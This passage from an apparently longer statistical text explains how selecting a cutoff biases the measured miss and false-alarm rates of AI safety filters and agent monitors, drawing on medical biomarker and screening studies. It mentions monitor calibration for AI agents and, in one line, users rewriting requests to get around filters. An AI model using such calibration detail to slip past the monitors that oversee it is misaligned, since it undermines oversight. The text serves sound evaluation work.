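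Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the mirror image of this rule to limit false alarms in monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the cutoff has to be the highest score among the harmless cases if there are 69 of them, but it can be the second-highest with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. One of Gao's data sets had only 23 harmless cases, too few for a 5% or 10% limit, so the procedure set no cutoff and the alarm never sounded. Gao doesn't count that zero false-alarm rate as a success. The rule also depends on new cases being like the old ones. On one data set, a cutoff certified for 10% gave 18.7% false alarms in the test, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between the test cases and those used to set the cutoff.

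Fixed-order testing extends the idea to candidates that have no natural boundary. Before looking at the data, the developer puts the candidates in order, usually starting with the one most likely to be safe. The developer then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that this keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe candidate to at most 5%. The developer can't certify an unsafe candidate unless the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

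The method is valid for any order, but a poor order can make it useless. If the developer ranks the ten filters using results from an earlier test, each can pass with up to four misses on the 200 runs, twice as many as Bonferroni allows. But if the first filter has five misses, the developer can't certify any of them.

### One band over every cutoff

Fixed-order testing needs a pass limit set in advance. A uniform band lets the developer choose any cutoff, for any reason, and read off a bound on its true miss rate. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives the width of this band. In its one-sided form, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the measured rate by more than ε at any cutoff is at most:

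exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5% with n = 200 gives ε = √(ln 20 / 400), or 8.7 percentage points. The two-sided version extends 9.6 points each way. A cutoff with no observed misses could therefore still have a true miss rate of 8.7%, so the band can't show that any cutoff meets a 5% limit. Showing that with this band would take 600 runs without a miss.

The band is so wide because it has the same width at every cutoff, including those that miss about half the outputs, where the measured miss rate varies most. With 200 runs, the standard error is 3.5 points at a true miss rate of 50% but only 1.5 points at 5%.

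The uniform band is more useful when data are plentiful. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe inputs and flag anything that looks unusual. Safe inputs are usually easier to collect than harmful ones. With 15,000 safe inputs, a one-sided band on the false-alarm rate would be one percentage point wide.

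The table compares the different ways to use 200 runs when the limit is 5% and the confidence level 95%.

| Method | Most misses allowed | Upper bound at that count |
|---|---|---|
| One filter picked in advance | 4 in 200 | 4.5% |
| Choice on 100 runs, measurement on the other 100 | 1 in 100 | 4.7% |
| Ten filters with Bonferroni | 2 in 200 | 4.6% |
| All cutoffs on one filter, using their order | 4 in 200 | 4.5% |
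| All cutoffs on one filter, using the uniform band | No count passes | 8.7% with no misses |

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) combines these ideas in a general method for choosing a trained model's settings. The developer lists the candidate settings and sets the limit on the error rate and the permitted chance of a mistake. For each candidate, the developer then computes a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. The percentages in the table of low counts above are p-values of this kind.

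The developer then applies Bonferroni, fixed-order testing or a similar procedure to the p-values. This produces a set of certified candidates, and with a probability of at least, say, 95%, every candidate in the set meets the limit. Because the guarantee covers the whole set, the developer can pick any member, for example the filter that blocks the fewest harmless outputs. The developer can even use the same runs to make that choice, "without concern about double-dipping", as Angelopoulos and colleagues put it.

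The guarantee is only that the chosen candidate meets the limit. If three filters pass with zero, one and two misses and the developer picks the one with zero, its measured miss rate of 0% is still a naive estimate.

Earlier methods of this type required the error rate to rise or fall steadily with a single setting. Learn then Test does not require this, so it also works with two cutoffs at once, or with an error rate that goes up and down as the cutoff changes.

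Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a compromise between Bonferroni and fixed-order testing. The developer starts from several points in the order and divides the permitted chance of a mistake among those starting points, not among all the candidates. With 20 starting points, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of a mistake, which permits two misses in 200 runs, whereas Bonferroni with 1,000 candidates would permit none. In their experiments, fixed-order testing found usable settings much more often than Bonferroni, whether it used one starting point or several.

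### Certified thresholds in recent work

Several papers from 2026 test how well these guarantees hold in practice. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies fast models that return a score instead of text, which can be used to decide whether to block a prompt or let it through. The paper tests six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 combinations of model and data set. Each limit caps the share of harmful prompts among those let through or, in document filtering, the share of relevant documents among those discarded.

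Choosing the most useful cutoff with a measured error rate within the limit led to an error rate above the limit on new data in 108 of 209 cases, or 51.7%. This is about what we would expect from the filter example, since a search that goes right up to the limit exceeds it on new data about half the time. With Learn then Test at 90% confidence, the error rate exceeded the limit in 12 of 153 cases, or 7.8%, and never by more than 3.5 percentage points. Some of those 12 may only reflect noise in the test data.

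Part of the improvement comes from returning no cutoff in the hard cases. Learn then Test found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of the 282 cases. At the 5% limit, it found one in only 10 of 47 cases, though all ten cutoffs stayed within the limit on new data.

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) compared the same kinds of rules on 5,037 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care, 71% of them false. Their system silences alarms that are probably false, and at most 5% of the silenced alarms are allowed to be genuine. They chose among 59 cutoffs in each of 15 repetitions.

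| Rule for accepting a cutoff | Repetitions with an accepted cutoff | Of these, within the limit on new alarms | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate within 5% | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
| Exact 95% bound within 5% | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
| Exact bound with Bonferroni | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

Using the exact bound without a correction is an easy mistake, because each bound is valid by itself. In an audit of an earlier draft, Syed and Yasaei found that their code had selected a candidate by its measured rate and then computed a bound for it, which doesn't control the error. The 15 repetitions reuse the same alarms, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate studies.

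Syed and Yasaei also tried adding a second cutoff, for signal quality, which raised the number of candidates from 59 to 885. With the larger correction this required, the number of repetitions with an accepted policy fell from 14 to 11, and the policies were no better. They estimated that every repetition would succeed with about 4,000 alarms for 885 candidates, compared with about 2,000 for 59. A developer should keep the list of candidates short and choose it before the test or on separate data.

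Splitting the data did worse here. When they made the choice on one part of the alarms and tested it on another, 6 of 15 repetitions succeeded with 59 candidates and 1 of 15 with 885. But this version was stricter than necessary, because the choice had to pass the corrected test on the first part before it was tested on the second. When they also used the first part to pick the number of candidates, 8 of 15 succeeded. They devised that rule after seeing the poor result with 885, so it needs a test on other data.

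Fixed-order testing didn't work for them because the error rate they limited is a share of the silenced alarms. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest cutoff silenced no alarms, so there was no evidence that it was safe and the procedure stopped at the first step. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which is about when language models should answer medical questions, reports a similar problem. Its testing order starts with the few highest-scoring answers, and a single wrong answer among them can end the search. *I-CALM* (2026) uses several starting points to get past the cutoffs with too little data. The miss rate in the filter example doesn't have this problem, because it is always a share of the same 200 harmful outputs.

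In *Unanimously Wrong*, calibration with a Bonferroni correction never exceeded the error limit on the test data in 50 random splits, while a simpler method without the correction sometimes did. The splits overlap, so these are not 50 independent successes.

Rules that pass a corrected bound often have error rates well below the limit. *ShiftGuard* applied a Bonferroni correction over 315 rules for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, its best-performing score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. Under this correction, even a rule that makes no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images to pass. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not meet the limit.

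*CURA* (2026) uses Learn then Test to set alarms for agents that operate a computer. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, the alarm went off on 2.4% of successful tasks but caught only 28% of failures. Raising the limit to 20% increased the share of failures caught to 61% and the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. These false-alarm rates were measured on the same tasks used to set the cutoffs, so they don't independently confirm the guarantee.

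### Three analyses of a breast-cancer trial

A German breast-cancer trial shows how much the method can matter on a single data set. The trial tested whether hormone therapy delays the cancer's return. Earlier studies had linked a larger benefit to having more progesterone receptors, the proteins that respond to progesterone. Zijun Gao used the 439 patients with complete records to choose a minimum receptor count for the therapy, and then tested whether the therapy worked in the patients who met that minimum.

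| Method | Minimum receptor count | Share of patients | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split into two halves | 16 | 62.4% | 0.41 |
| Bonferroni over 19 preset cutoffs | 1 | 85.6% | 0.017 |
| Selective randomization test | 1 | 85.6% | 0.0016 |

Here the p-value is the chance of an apparent benefit at least this large if the therapy did nothing for the selected patients. At the usual 5% level, the other two methods gave clear evidence of a benefit, but the split would not have.

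The selective randomization test sorts the patients by receptor count and, starting from the lowest counts, reveals in small batches who received the therapy. When a batch shows enough sign of a benefit, the search stops and everyone with a higher count forms the selected group. The choice of group never uses these patients' treatment assignments, so they serve as held-out data. The test then randomly reassigns the treatments within the group many times and checks how often this produces a benefit as large as the one observed.

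This approach tests the effect on all of the roughly 375 patients above the cutoff, whereas a random split tests it on only about 140. It also avoids the Bonferroni correction, which multiplied the p-value by 19.

The trial can't show which cutoff is right, and another random split might have given a much lower p-value. Gao's simulations are better evidence because the true effect was known. In them, the selective test had about as much power as a test with the right group specified in advance, and more than either of the other methods.

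A developer could use the same approach to estimate what share of a filter's flagged outputs are harmful. The developer would check outputs by hand from the lowest score upwards, stop at a suitable cutoff, and use the unchecked outputs above it for the estimate. The approach would have no advantage for the miss rate, because the order-statistic rule already uses all 200 runs.

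## Simulation and resampling studies of the bias from choosing a cutoff

The best measurements of this bias come from medicine, where researchers routinely have to choose cutoffs. A biomarker is a blood or tissue measurement, usually on a continuous scale, but a doctor must either give a treatment or withhold it. Researchers therefore look for the value above which a treatment works well enough. They often use the same trial to choose that value and to report how well the treatment works in patients above it.

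Medical researchers can check a reported result against the truth. In a simulated trial, they set the true effect themselves. In a resampling study, they draw many small samples from the pooled records of thousands of patients and treat the result from the full records as the truth. Comparable studies of release thresholds for AI models are scarce.

### How a drug trial resembles a release decision

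Drug companies often choose a cutoff in phase II, a fairly small trial that explores whether a treatment works and for whom. If the effect looks large enough, the company makes a "go" decision and runs a larger phase III trial to confirm it. *Looking ahead in early-phase trial design to improve the drug development process* models this path with a phase II trial that picks a biomarker cutoff and a phase III trial in the patients above it.

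| Drug trial | Test of a safety filter |
|---|---|
| Patient | Run |
| Biomarker cutoff | Filter cutoff |
| Treatment effect above the cutoff | Miss rate at the cutoff |
| Smallest effect worth pursuing | Pass limit |
| Distance between the two | Safety margin |
| Decision to go on to phase III | Decision to release |

The comparison is weakest for the cutoff itself. A biomarker cutoff determines which patients count towards the result, so a high cutoff leaves few patients and a noisy estimate, whereas a filter's miss rate is calculated from all 200 harmful outputs wherever the cutoff is set. Diagnostic tests are a closer match because their sensitivity, the share of ill people they detect, is one minus the miss rate.

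Trials are also much noisier than filter tests. A trial's effect is a difference between two groups of patients, and each group may have only a few dozen members. In one of the simulations below, the standard error of the effect is 17.5 percentage points, about ten times that of the filter's miss rate on 200 runs. The direction and causes of the bias therefore carry over to filter tests better than its size does.

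Unlike patients, some users try to get around the cutoff by rewriting their requests. A filter can therefore do worse after release than in testing, even if its test result had no selection bias.

Finally, a drug that gets a go decision is tested again on new patients before it reaches the market, whereas an AI model may reach its users without a second test. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* reports that about 45% of phase III trials fail, though selection bias is only one possible reason.

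### Choosing a biomarker cutoff in simulated trials

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bias correction in treatment effect estimates following data-driven biomarker cutoff selection*, simulated the choice of a cutoff. Each simulated trial had 20, 40, 60 or 100 patients on a new treatment and the same number on a control. The effect is the share of patients who respond to the treatment minus the share who respond to the control.

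They expressed the biomarker as a rank between 0 and 1, so that a cutoff of 0.3 keeps the top 70% of patients. Some simulated trials had two candidate cutoffs, 0.3 and 0.6, and others had five, from 0.2 to 0.6. The treatment worked better in patients with a higher biomarker, and they tried two strengths of this relationship. Their formula implies these approximate true effects:

| Scenario | Patients above 0.3 | Patients above 0.6 |
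|---|---|---|
| Weaker relationship | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Stronger relationship | 0.13 | 0.15 |

They compared two rules for choosing the cutoff. The largest-effect rule takes the cutoff with the largest observed effect. The largest-group rule takes the largest group in which the data give at least a 70% probability that the true effect exceeds 0.15, or none if no group qualifies.

In one of the simulations, the true effect in the selected group was 0.09, but the average estimate was 0.18. With a decision boundary of 0.15, a treatment that should have been stopped would have gone ahead.

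A normal approximation gives the same figure for the largest-effect rule in the weaker scenario, with two cutoffs and 40 patients per arm. Only about 16 patients in each arm are above 0.6, so the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.175, twice the true effect. The rule chooses the 0.6 cutoff slightly more than half the time, and the estimate then averages 0.18. The average would be 0.21 with 20 patients per arm and 0.14 with 100.

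The simulations showed the same pattern. The bias was larger in smaller trials and when the biomarker mattered less. Under the largest-effect rule, it was also larger for higher cutoffs, which leave fewer patients.

### Why the lowest cutoff was unbiased

When the largest-effect rule chose the lowest cutoff, the estimate had almost no bias. This is surprising, because the rule chose that cutoff, like any other, for having the largest effect.

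With cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.6, the patients above 0.3 form a middle band between the two cutoffs and a top band above 0.6. The 0.3 cutoff is chosen only when the observed effect is larger in the middle band than in the top band. In trials where it was chosen, Zhang and colleagues found that the estimated effect was too high in the middle band and too low in the top band, and that the two errors balanced out.

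A short calculation explains why they balance. Let A be the observed effect in the top band, B the observed effect in the middle band, and n_A and n_B the numbers of patients in them. The result for the 0.3 cutoff is the average of A and B, weighted by the number of patients. If individual patients' results vary equally in both bands, the variances of A and B are σ²/n_A and σ²/n_B. The covariance between the weighted average and the difference A − B is then:

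[n_A × σ²/n_A − n_B × σ²/n_B] / (n_A + n_B) = 0

The choice of cutoff depends only on A − B, which is uncorrelated with the result for the 0.3 cutoff. We therefore can't tell from the choice of 0.3 whether its result was lucky. The same argument works with five cutoffs, where the result for the 0.2 cutoff was almost unbiased.

This exception depends on choosing by the size of the effect. Liu and Laird (2016), in *Bias Correction in Biomarker Threshold Studies*, chose by the test statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error. In one of their scenarios, the treatment halved the risk for 40% of patients and did nothing for the rest, so the true hazard ratio for the whole population (the risk with treatment relative to the risk without it) was about 0.8. With 50 patients per arm and five candidates, the whole population was chosen in 56 of 500 simulated trials, and its reported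 hazard ratio in those trials averaged 0.65. When chance exaggerates the benefit in the whole population, its test statistic rises and it is more likely to be chosen.

This exception doesn't apply to filter cutoffs either. Each cutoff's miss rate is calculated over all the harmful outputs, so none is a weighted average of the results for the others.

### When more candidates lower the bias

Adding cutoffs had opposite effects under the two rules. Under the largest-effect rule, going from two candidates to five increased the bias whenever the same cutoff won. With five candidates, 0.6 has to beat four other cutoffs instead of just 0.3, which usually takes more luck.

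Under the largest-group rule, the bias at a given cutoff fell when there were more candidates. But the rule had a larger bias to begin with, and the bias appeared at every cutoff. With 40 patients per arm and no prior information about the effect, the group above 0.3 needs an observed effect of about 0.22 to qualify. Its true effect in the weaker scenario is 0.08, so whenever the group qualifies, the observed effect is at least 0.14 too high.

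Kirchner and Götte (2019), in *Reproducing subgroup findings*, give a simpler example of the effect of such a requirement. With two equally good candidates, requiring the winner's estimate to exceed the true value by half a standard error raises its average bias from 0.56 to 1.19 standard errors, and only 52% of trials then have a winner.

More candidates reduce the bias under the largest-group rule. If the only candidates are 0.3 and 0.6, the rule takes the group above 0.3 whenever it qualifies, even when its result is extremely lucky. Under the same normal approximation, the average bias is then about 0.21.

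With five candidates, the rule selects the group above 0.3 only if the larger group above 0.2 fails to qualify. About 28 of the larger group's 32 patients per arm are also in the smaller group, so an extremely lucky result in the smaller group would usually make the larger one qualify too. The rule therefore selects the group above 0.3 mostly in trials where that group barely qualified, and its average bias falls to about 0.17.

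Using five candidate cutoffs instead of two can only raise the chance that at least one group qualifies, because the five include the original two. In the weaker scenario, any group that qualifies does so by mistake, so the extra cutoffs don't make the decision any safer. The earlier example of testing filters one at a time had the same problem.

A developer who chooses the least restrictive cutoff that still passes is following something close to the largest-group rule. The number of cutoffs tried is then a poor guide to the size of the bias, because the bias also depends on the selection rule. The developer should report both the number of cutoffs tried and the rule used to choose among them.

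### Up to 17 cutoffs in survival trials

Liu and Laird measured how much the number of cutoffs matters when the outcome is the time until an event such as death. They ran 500 simulated trials for each combination of settings. The table shows results for simulations in which the treatment works equally well for everyone, and a hazard ratio of 1 means it has no effect.

| Patients per arm | True ratio 1, 5 cutoffs | True ratio 1, 17 cutoffs | True ratio 0.5, 5 cutoffs | True ratio 0.5, 17 cutoffs |
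|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.799 | 0.758 | 0.447 | 0.435 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.831 | 0.475 | 0.472 |
| 500 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.499 | 0.496 |

In the smallest trials, a treatment with no effect appeared to reduce the risk by 20% with five cutoffs and by 24% with 17. Testing a coarser grid of cutoffs removes little of the bias because the groups overlap and their errors are correlated.

The bias also depended on how well the treatment worked. With 500 patients per arm, the bias had almost disappeared for the treatment that halved the risk, but the treatment with no effect still appeared to reduce the risk by 6% or 7%. An effective treatment shows its clearest result in the largest group, so chance has less influence.

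Choosing a cutoff can also make pure noise look statistically significant. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher's *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection* measured the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA in 109 breast-cancer patients, and looked for the cutoff that best separated patients with good and bad outcomes. The best cutoff was 10.7%, with a p-value of 0.007.

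They then shuffled the tumour measurements among the patients, which removed any connection with the outcome, and searched for the best cutoff again. In 100 repetitions, 44 gave a p-value below 0.05, when about five would be expected by chance. A correction for the search reduced that number to five. It also raised the p-value in the real data from 0.007 to 0.123, which is no longer good evidence that the measurement predicts the outcome.

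Confidence intervals had the same problem, and it was worst when the measurement had little or no effect. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 patients each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 59.5% of the time when the measurement had no effect, 75.2% when patients above the true cutoff had 1.35 times the risk of the others, and 94.4% when they had 1.65 times the risk.

### Cutoffs for diagnostic tests

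A diagnostic test must separate ill people from healthy ones, much as a filter must separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data driven selection*, chose the cutoff that maximized the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears.

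In the basic scenario, test results averaged 100 in healthy people and 120 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The best cutoff was 110, where sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. The simulation included 2,000 studies for each sample size, with half the people ill.

| People in the study | Median reported sensitivity | Studies that overstated sensitivity by more than 5 points |
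|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 60% |
| 200 | 86% | 27% |

The true sensitivity was 84%, but a typical study of 40 people reported 90%. Even with 200 people, more than a quarter of the studies overstated sensitivity by more than five points. Leeflang and colleagues suggest using at least 100 ill and 100 healthy people to estimate a cutoff from the data.

When one group was much smaller than the other, the measure calculated from the smaller group was more biased. With 10% of people ill, the median bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity, which is measured on ill people, and 3.6 for specificity, which is measured on healthy people. With 90% ill, it was 2.2 points for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity. A developer with thousands of harmless outputs but few harmful ones therefore has most reason to worry about bias in the miss rate. The shape of the distribution of test results made little difference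 to the bias on average.

They also tried cross-validation, leaving out one person at a time and choosing the cutoff again from the rest. In samples of 40 people, the median error in sensitivity then ranged from two points too low to four points too high. Specificity came out one to five points too low, which they could not explain. Assuming a normal distribution worked well when the test results followed one, but otherwise the estimates were sometimes worse than the uncorrected ones.

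Leeflang and colleagues also looked for the bias in published studies. In five systematic reviews, some studies had set the cutoff in advance and others had chosen it from their own data. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number, was 1.71 times higher when the cutoff came from the data. This is equivalent to reporting 87.4% for both sensitivity and specificity instead of 84%.

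This comparison is less conclusive than the simulations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 2.82, so the true difference could be very small, and the two kinds of study may have differed in other ways. But the comparison suggests that the bias affects published results.

### Resampling depression questionnaires

Simulated test results may be tidier than real ones. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by pooling real data from 100 studies of a common depression questionnaire. The studies covered 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. In the full data, a cutoff of 8 had the highest Youden index, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

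They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found the best cutoff in each sample. The table shows how far the average results at these cutoffs were from the results at a cutoff of 8 in the full data.

| People in the sample | Sensitivity, points too high | Specificity, points too high | Sensitivity with the cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
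| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The last column is the control, in which every sample used the same cutoff. The bias almost disappeared even though the samples were just as small. The error therefore came from choosing the cutoff, and small samples made it larger.

Sensitivity had more bias because only one person in ten had depression. A sample of 100 contains about ten cases, and a sample of 1,000 contains about 100. The developer's 200 harmful outputs match the number of cases in a depression study of about 2,000 people.

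The sensitivity figures partly reflect real differences between cutoffs. A cutoff of 5 will catch more people with depression than a cutoff of 8, but also raise more false alarms. The sum of sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem, because no cutoff has a higher true sum than 8 does. In samples of 100, the reported sum was on average 7.0 points above that maximum. So the selected cutoffs overstated their own true sum by at least 7.0 points on average, and by more if some samples picked a worse cutoff than 8.

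The selected cutoffs varied widely. In samples of 100 people, they ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of samples. In samples of 1,000, they ranged from 5 to 11, and the cutoff was 8 in 33% of samples. All the samples came from the same pool of people, so the variation was due to chance.

Researchers often attribute differences in the best cutoff to the kind of patients in each study. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. Three-quarters of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended their own cutoff for their population. A developer who finds that each new model needs a different filter cutoff should likewise check whether chance could explain the differences.

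*Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) had found much the same with another questionnaire, which screens for depression around childbirth. In samples drawn from 13,255 people, sensitivity was on average seven percentage points too high in samples of 100 and one point too high in samples of 1,000. Specificity was about one point too low at every sample size.

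### Overestimated chances of success

A company deciding whether to start a phase III trial wants to know how likely the trial is to succeed. That depends on the true effect, which the company doesn't know, so it can estimate a "probability of success" by averaging the chance of success over the plausible effects, with more weight on those close to the phase II result. A developer could similarly ask how likely a filter is to pass again on new runs.

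Götte, Kirchner and Sailer (2017), in *Probability of success for phase III after exploratory biomarker analysis*, simulated how selection affects this estimate. Their simulated phase II trial had 120 patients and six yes-or-no biomarkers, each dividing the patients into two subgroups. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of responding with the treatment divided by the odds without it.

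Kirchner and Götte report results from 5,000 simulated development programmes in which the biomarkers mattered. If the odds ratio for all patients was above 2.3, the treatment went on to phase III for everyone. If it was below 1.1, development stopped. Otherwise, the subgroup with the largest observed effect went on to a trial of 386 patients, which had a 90% chance of success if the true odds ratio was 2. The estimated probability of success for the selected subgroup was nearly always above 80%, but the true probability was often 80% or lower.

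The estimated probability of success can also be too low. Suppose a subgroup of 60 patients has a true odds ratio of 2, which gives a true 90% chance of success, and phase II happens to estimate the odds ratio correctly. An estimate from 60 patients is very uncertain, so averaging the chance of success over the effect sizes consistent with it gives only about 68%. If selection had inflated the estimated odds ratio to 3.2, the average would be about 90%.

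The company would then estimate the probability of success correctly but the effect very inaccurately. Götte and colleagues found that the two errors can cancel out in this way, depending on the true effects, so they recommend simulating the planned programme before running it. The cancellation does not help with a safety margin, because the margin depends on the size of the effect.

Kirchner and Götte give a real example from a trial of 120 patients with ovarian cancer. The odds ratio was 1.52 for all patients but 3.47 for those at a less advanced stage, the largest of 12 subgroup results. Without correction for the selection, the estimated probability that a future trial of 510 patients would succeed was 52% with all patients and 89% with the selected subgroup.

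## Bootstrap correction and approximate Bayesian computation in simulated trials

A developer who used every run to choose a threshold may have no fresh runs to measure it on. The developer can then only estimate how much of the chosen threshold's margin is due to luck and subtract that part. Medical statisticians have tried two methods for this with biomarker cutoffs. The bootstrap correction repeats the choice on resampled data. Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, simulates many trials and keeps those that resemble the real one.

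### Rosenkranz's bootstrap correction

In a real trial, nobody knows the true effect, so nobody can tell how much of the winner's result is luck. A resample is different, because its patients come from the original data. The true effect behind a resample is simply the original estimate, which is known. The statistician G. K. Rosenkranz used this fact in 2014 to correct estimates after a selection. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to cutoffs in six steps:

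1. Apply the selection rule to the original data. Record the chosen cutoff and its estimated effect.
2. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original patients, with repeats allowed, keeping each patient's biomarker value, treatment and outcome together.
3. Apply the same selection rule to the new data set. Record the cutoff it chooses and the estimate there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
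5. Average the estimates from the resamples that chose the same cutoff as the original data.
6. Report twice the original estimate minus this average.

The last step is a subtraction of the estimated bias. If θ̂ is the original estimate and h is the average from step 5, the estimated bias is h − θ̂, and the corrected estimate is:

θ̂ − (h − θ̂) = 2θ̂ − h

Step 5 leaves out resamples that led to a different cutoff, because the bias can differ between cutoffs. In the simulated trials of the previous section, the largest-effect rule inflated the estimate at the 0.6 cutoff but not at 0.3.

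In an invented example, a developer tests filters A and B on the same 200 harmful outputs. A misses eight (4.0%) and B misses 11 (5.5%), so the developer picks A. The developer then draws 1,000 resamples of 200 outputs and counts each filter's misses in every one. A wins in 760 resamples, and its miss rate in those 760 averages 3.6%. This is 0.4 points below its 4.0% rate in the original sample, so the estimated bias from picking the winner is 0.4 points. Adding this to the original rate gives a corrected estimate of 4.4%, which reduces the margin against a 5% limit from 1.0 point to 0.6.

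The correction depends on how close the two filters' miss counts were. If the filters' errors are independent and B had also missed eight outputs, the correction would be about 0.8 points. If B had missed 20, it would be almost zero.

None of this requires new runs of the model. The developer only needs a table that records which filter missed which output.

### The ABC rejection algorithm

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over a parameter's plausible values before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The usual formula for this update requires the probability of the observed data under each parameter value, which can be hard to calculate after a search for a cutoff. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) uses simulation instead of this formula.

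Götte and co-workers applied ABC to biomarker subgroups in 2017 and to cutoffs in survival trials in 2020. Zhang and colleagues adapted their algorithm to trials in which each patient either responds or does not. They assume that the chance of a response, p, follows a logistic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂m + β₃xm

Here x is the patient's biomarker rank between 0 and 1, and m is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control. The coefficient β₃ determines how much the treatment effect grows with the biomarker. The algorithm then runs as follows:

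1. Draw a value for each of the four coefficients from its prior.
2. Simulate a trial of the same size with these coefficients. Biomarker ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin flip assigns each patient to an arm.
3. Calculate the summary statistics, which are the response rates in both arms, for all patients and for the patients above each cutoff.
4. Keep the draw if every simulated rate is within a tolerance ε of the observed rate. Otherwise discard it.
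5. For each draw kept, calculate the true effect that its coefficients imply above the cutoff chosen in the real trial.
6. After many draws, report the median of these effects.

A small tolerance ε discards nearly every draw, while a large one keeps simulated trials that don't look much like the real one and leaves the estimate closer to the prior. With two cutoffs, a simulated trial already has to match the real one on six rates, and with five cutoffs it has to match on 12. With 40 patients per arm, only about 16 in each arm are above the 0.6 cutoff, so the response rate among them moves in steps of about six percentage points.

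### Where the ABC correction comes from

The acceptance step doesn't use the selection rule. Adding it would change little, because a simulated trial whose rates all match the real ones would normally lead to the same cutoff. ABC therefore doesn't measure the effect of the search, and any correction has to come from the prior and the assumed model.

This example shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the best of ten filters missed seven of 200 outputs, or 3.5%, and the developer gives each filter's true miss rate its own independent prior. The other nine results then do not affect the estimate for the best filter. The table shows its posterior median under three priors.

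| Prior for the true miss rate | Posterior median |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely | 3.8% |
| Centred on 6%, standard deviation 1 point | 5.3% |
| Centred on 3%, standard deviation 1 point | 3.1% |

If the prior matched the real spread of true miss rates among such filters, the estimate would be about right on average, even for filters selected for their good results. But an optimistic prior produces a wider margin than the uncorrected 1.5 points, and nothing in the method's output reveals this.

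Zhang and colleagues compared three priors. The one centred on the true coefficients worked best, but nobody would have it in practice. A standard normal prior for every coefficient also reduced the bias. They suspected this was a coincidence, because the true coefficients were all close to zero, where that prior is centred. When they changed β₁ from 0 to 0.3, the standard normal prior no longer gave consistently reliable estimates.

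They took the third prior from a logistic regression on the trial's own data, using the estimated coefficients and their standard errors. They used this prior for the comparison with the bootstrap because it is the only one of the three that adapts to the trial. Its drawback is that it uses the same data twice, once in the prior and again in the acceptance step.

### How the two methods compared

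Zhang and colleagues tested the bootstrap correction with two candidate cutoffs, all four trial sizes, both strengths of the biomarker and both selection rules. The correction reduced the bias wherever the naive estimate was biased. Where the largest-effect rule chose the 0.3 cutoff and the naive estimate was already unbiased, the corrected estimate stayed unbiased.

ABC takes so much computation that, apart from the check with the changed coefficient, they ran it in only one setting, which had the weaker biomarker, two cutoffs and 40 patients per arm. The table shows the results for that setting.

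| Selection rule | Bootstrap correction | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | Reduced the bias | Reduced the bias, but by less |
| Largest group that qualifies | Reduced the bias at both cutoffs | Reduced the bias only at 0.6 |

A likely reason for the failure at 0.3 is that the group above this threshold contains 70% of the patients. The regression uses all the patients, so if this large group did well by luck, the fitted curve is too high, and so is the prior. The group above 0.6 is smaller, so the other patients' results can bring down an estimate that is too high.

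The bootstrap estimates had larger standard errors than either the ABC or the naive estimates. The correction itself adds to the spread, because it is large for candidates that barely win and small for clear winners, which tend to have more impressive results already. Bootstrap correction therefore gives a developer a margin that is less biased on average but also less precise.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the bootstrap because it needs no prior and takes much less computation than approximate Bayesian computation. They consider the remaining bias negligible, which is hard to reconcile with what theory predicts for nearly tied candidates.

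### Why the bootstrap corrects too little near a tie

Suppose two filters are equally good. One will usually be ahead on the original runs by luck. The bootstrap treats this lead as a real difference, so the leader needs less luck to win a resample than it needed to win the original test. The bootstrap therefore underestimates the bias.

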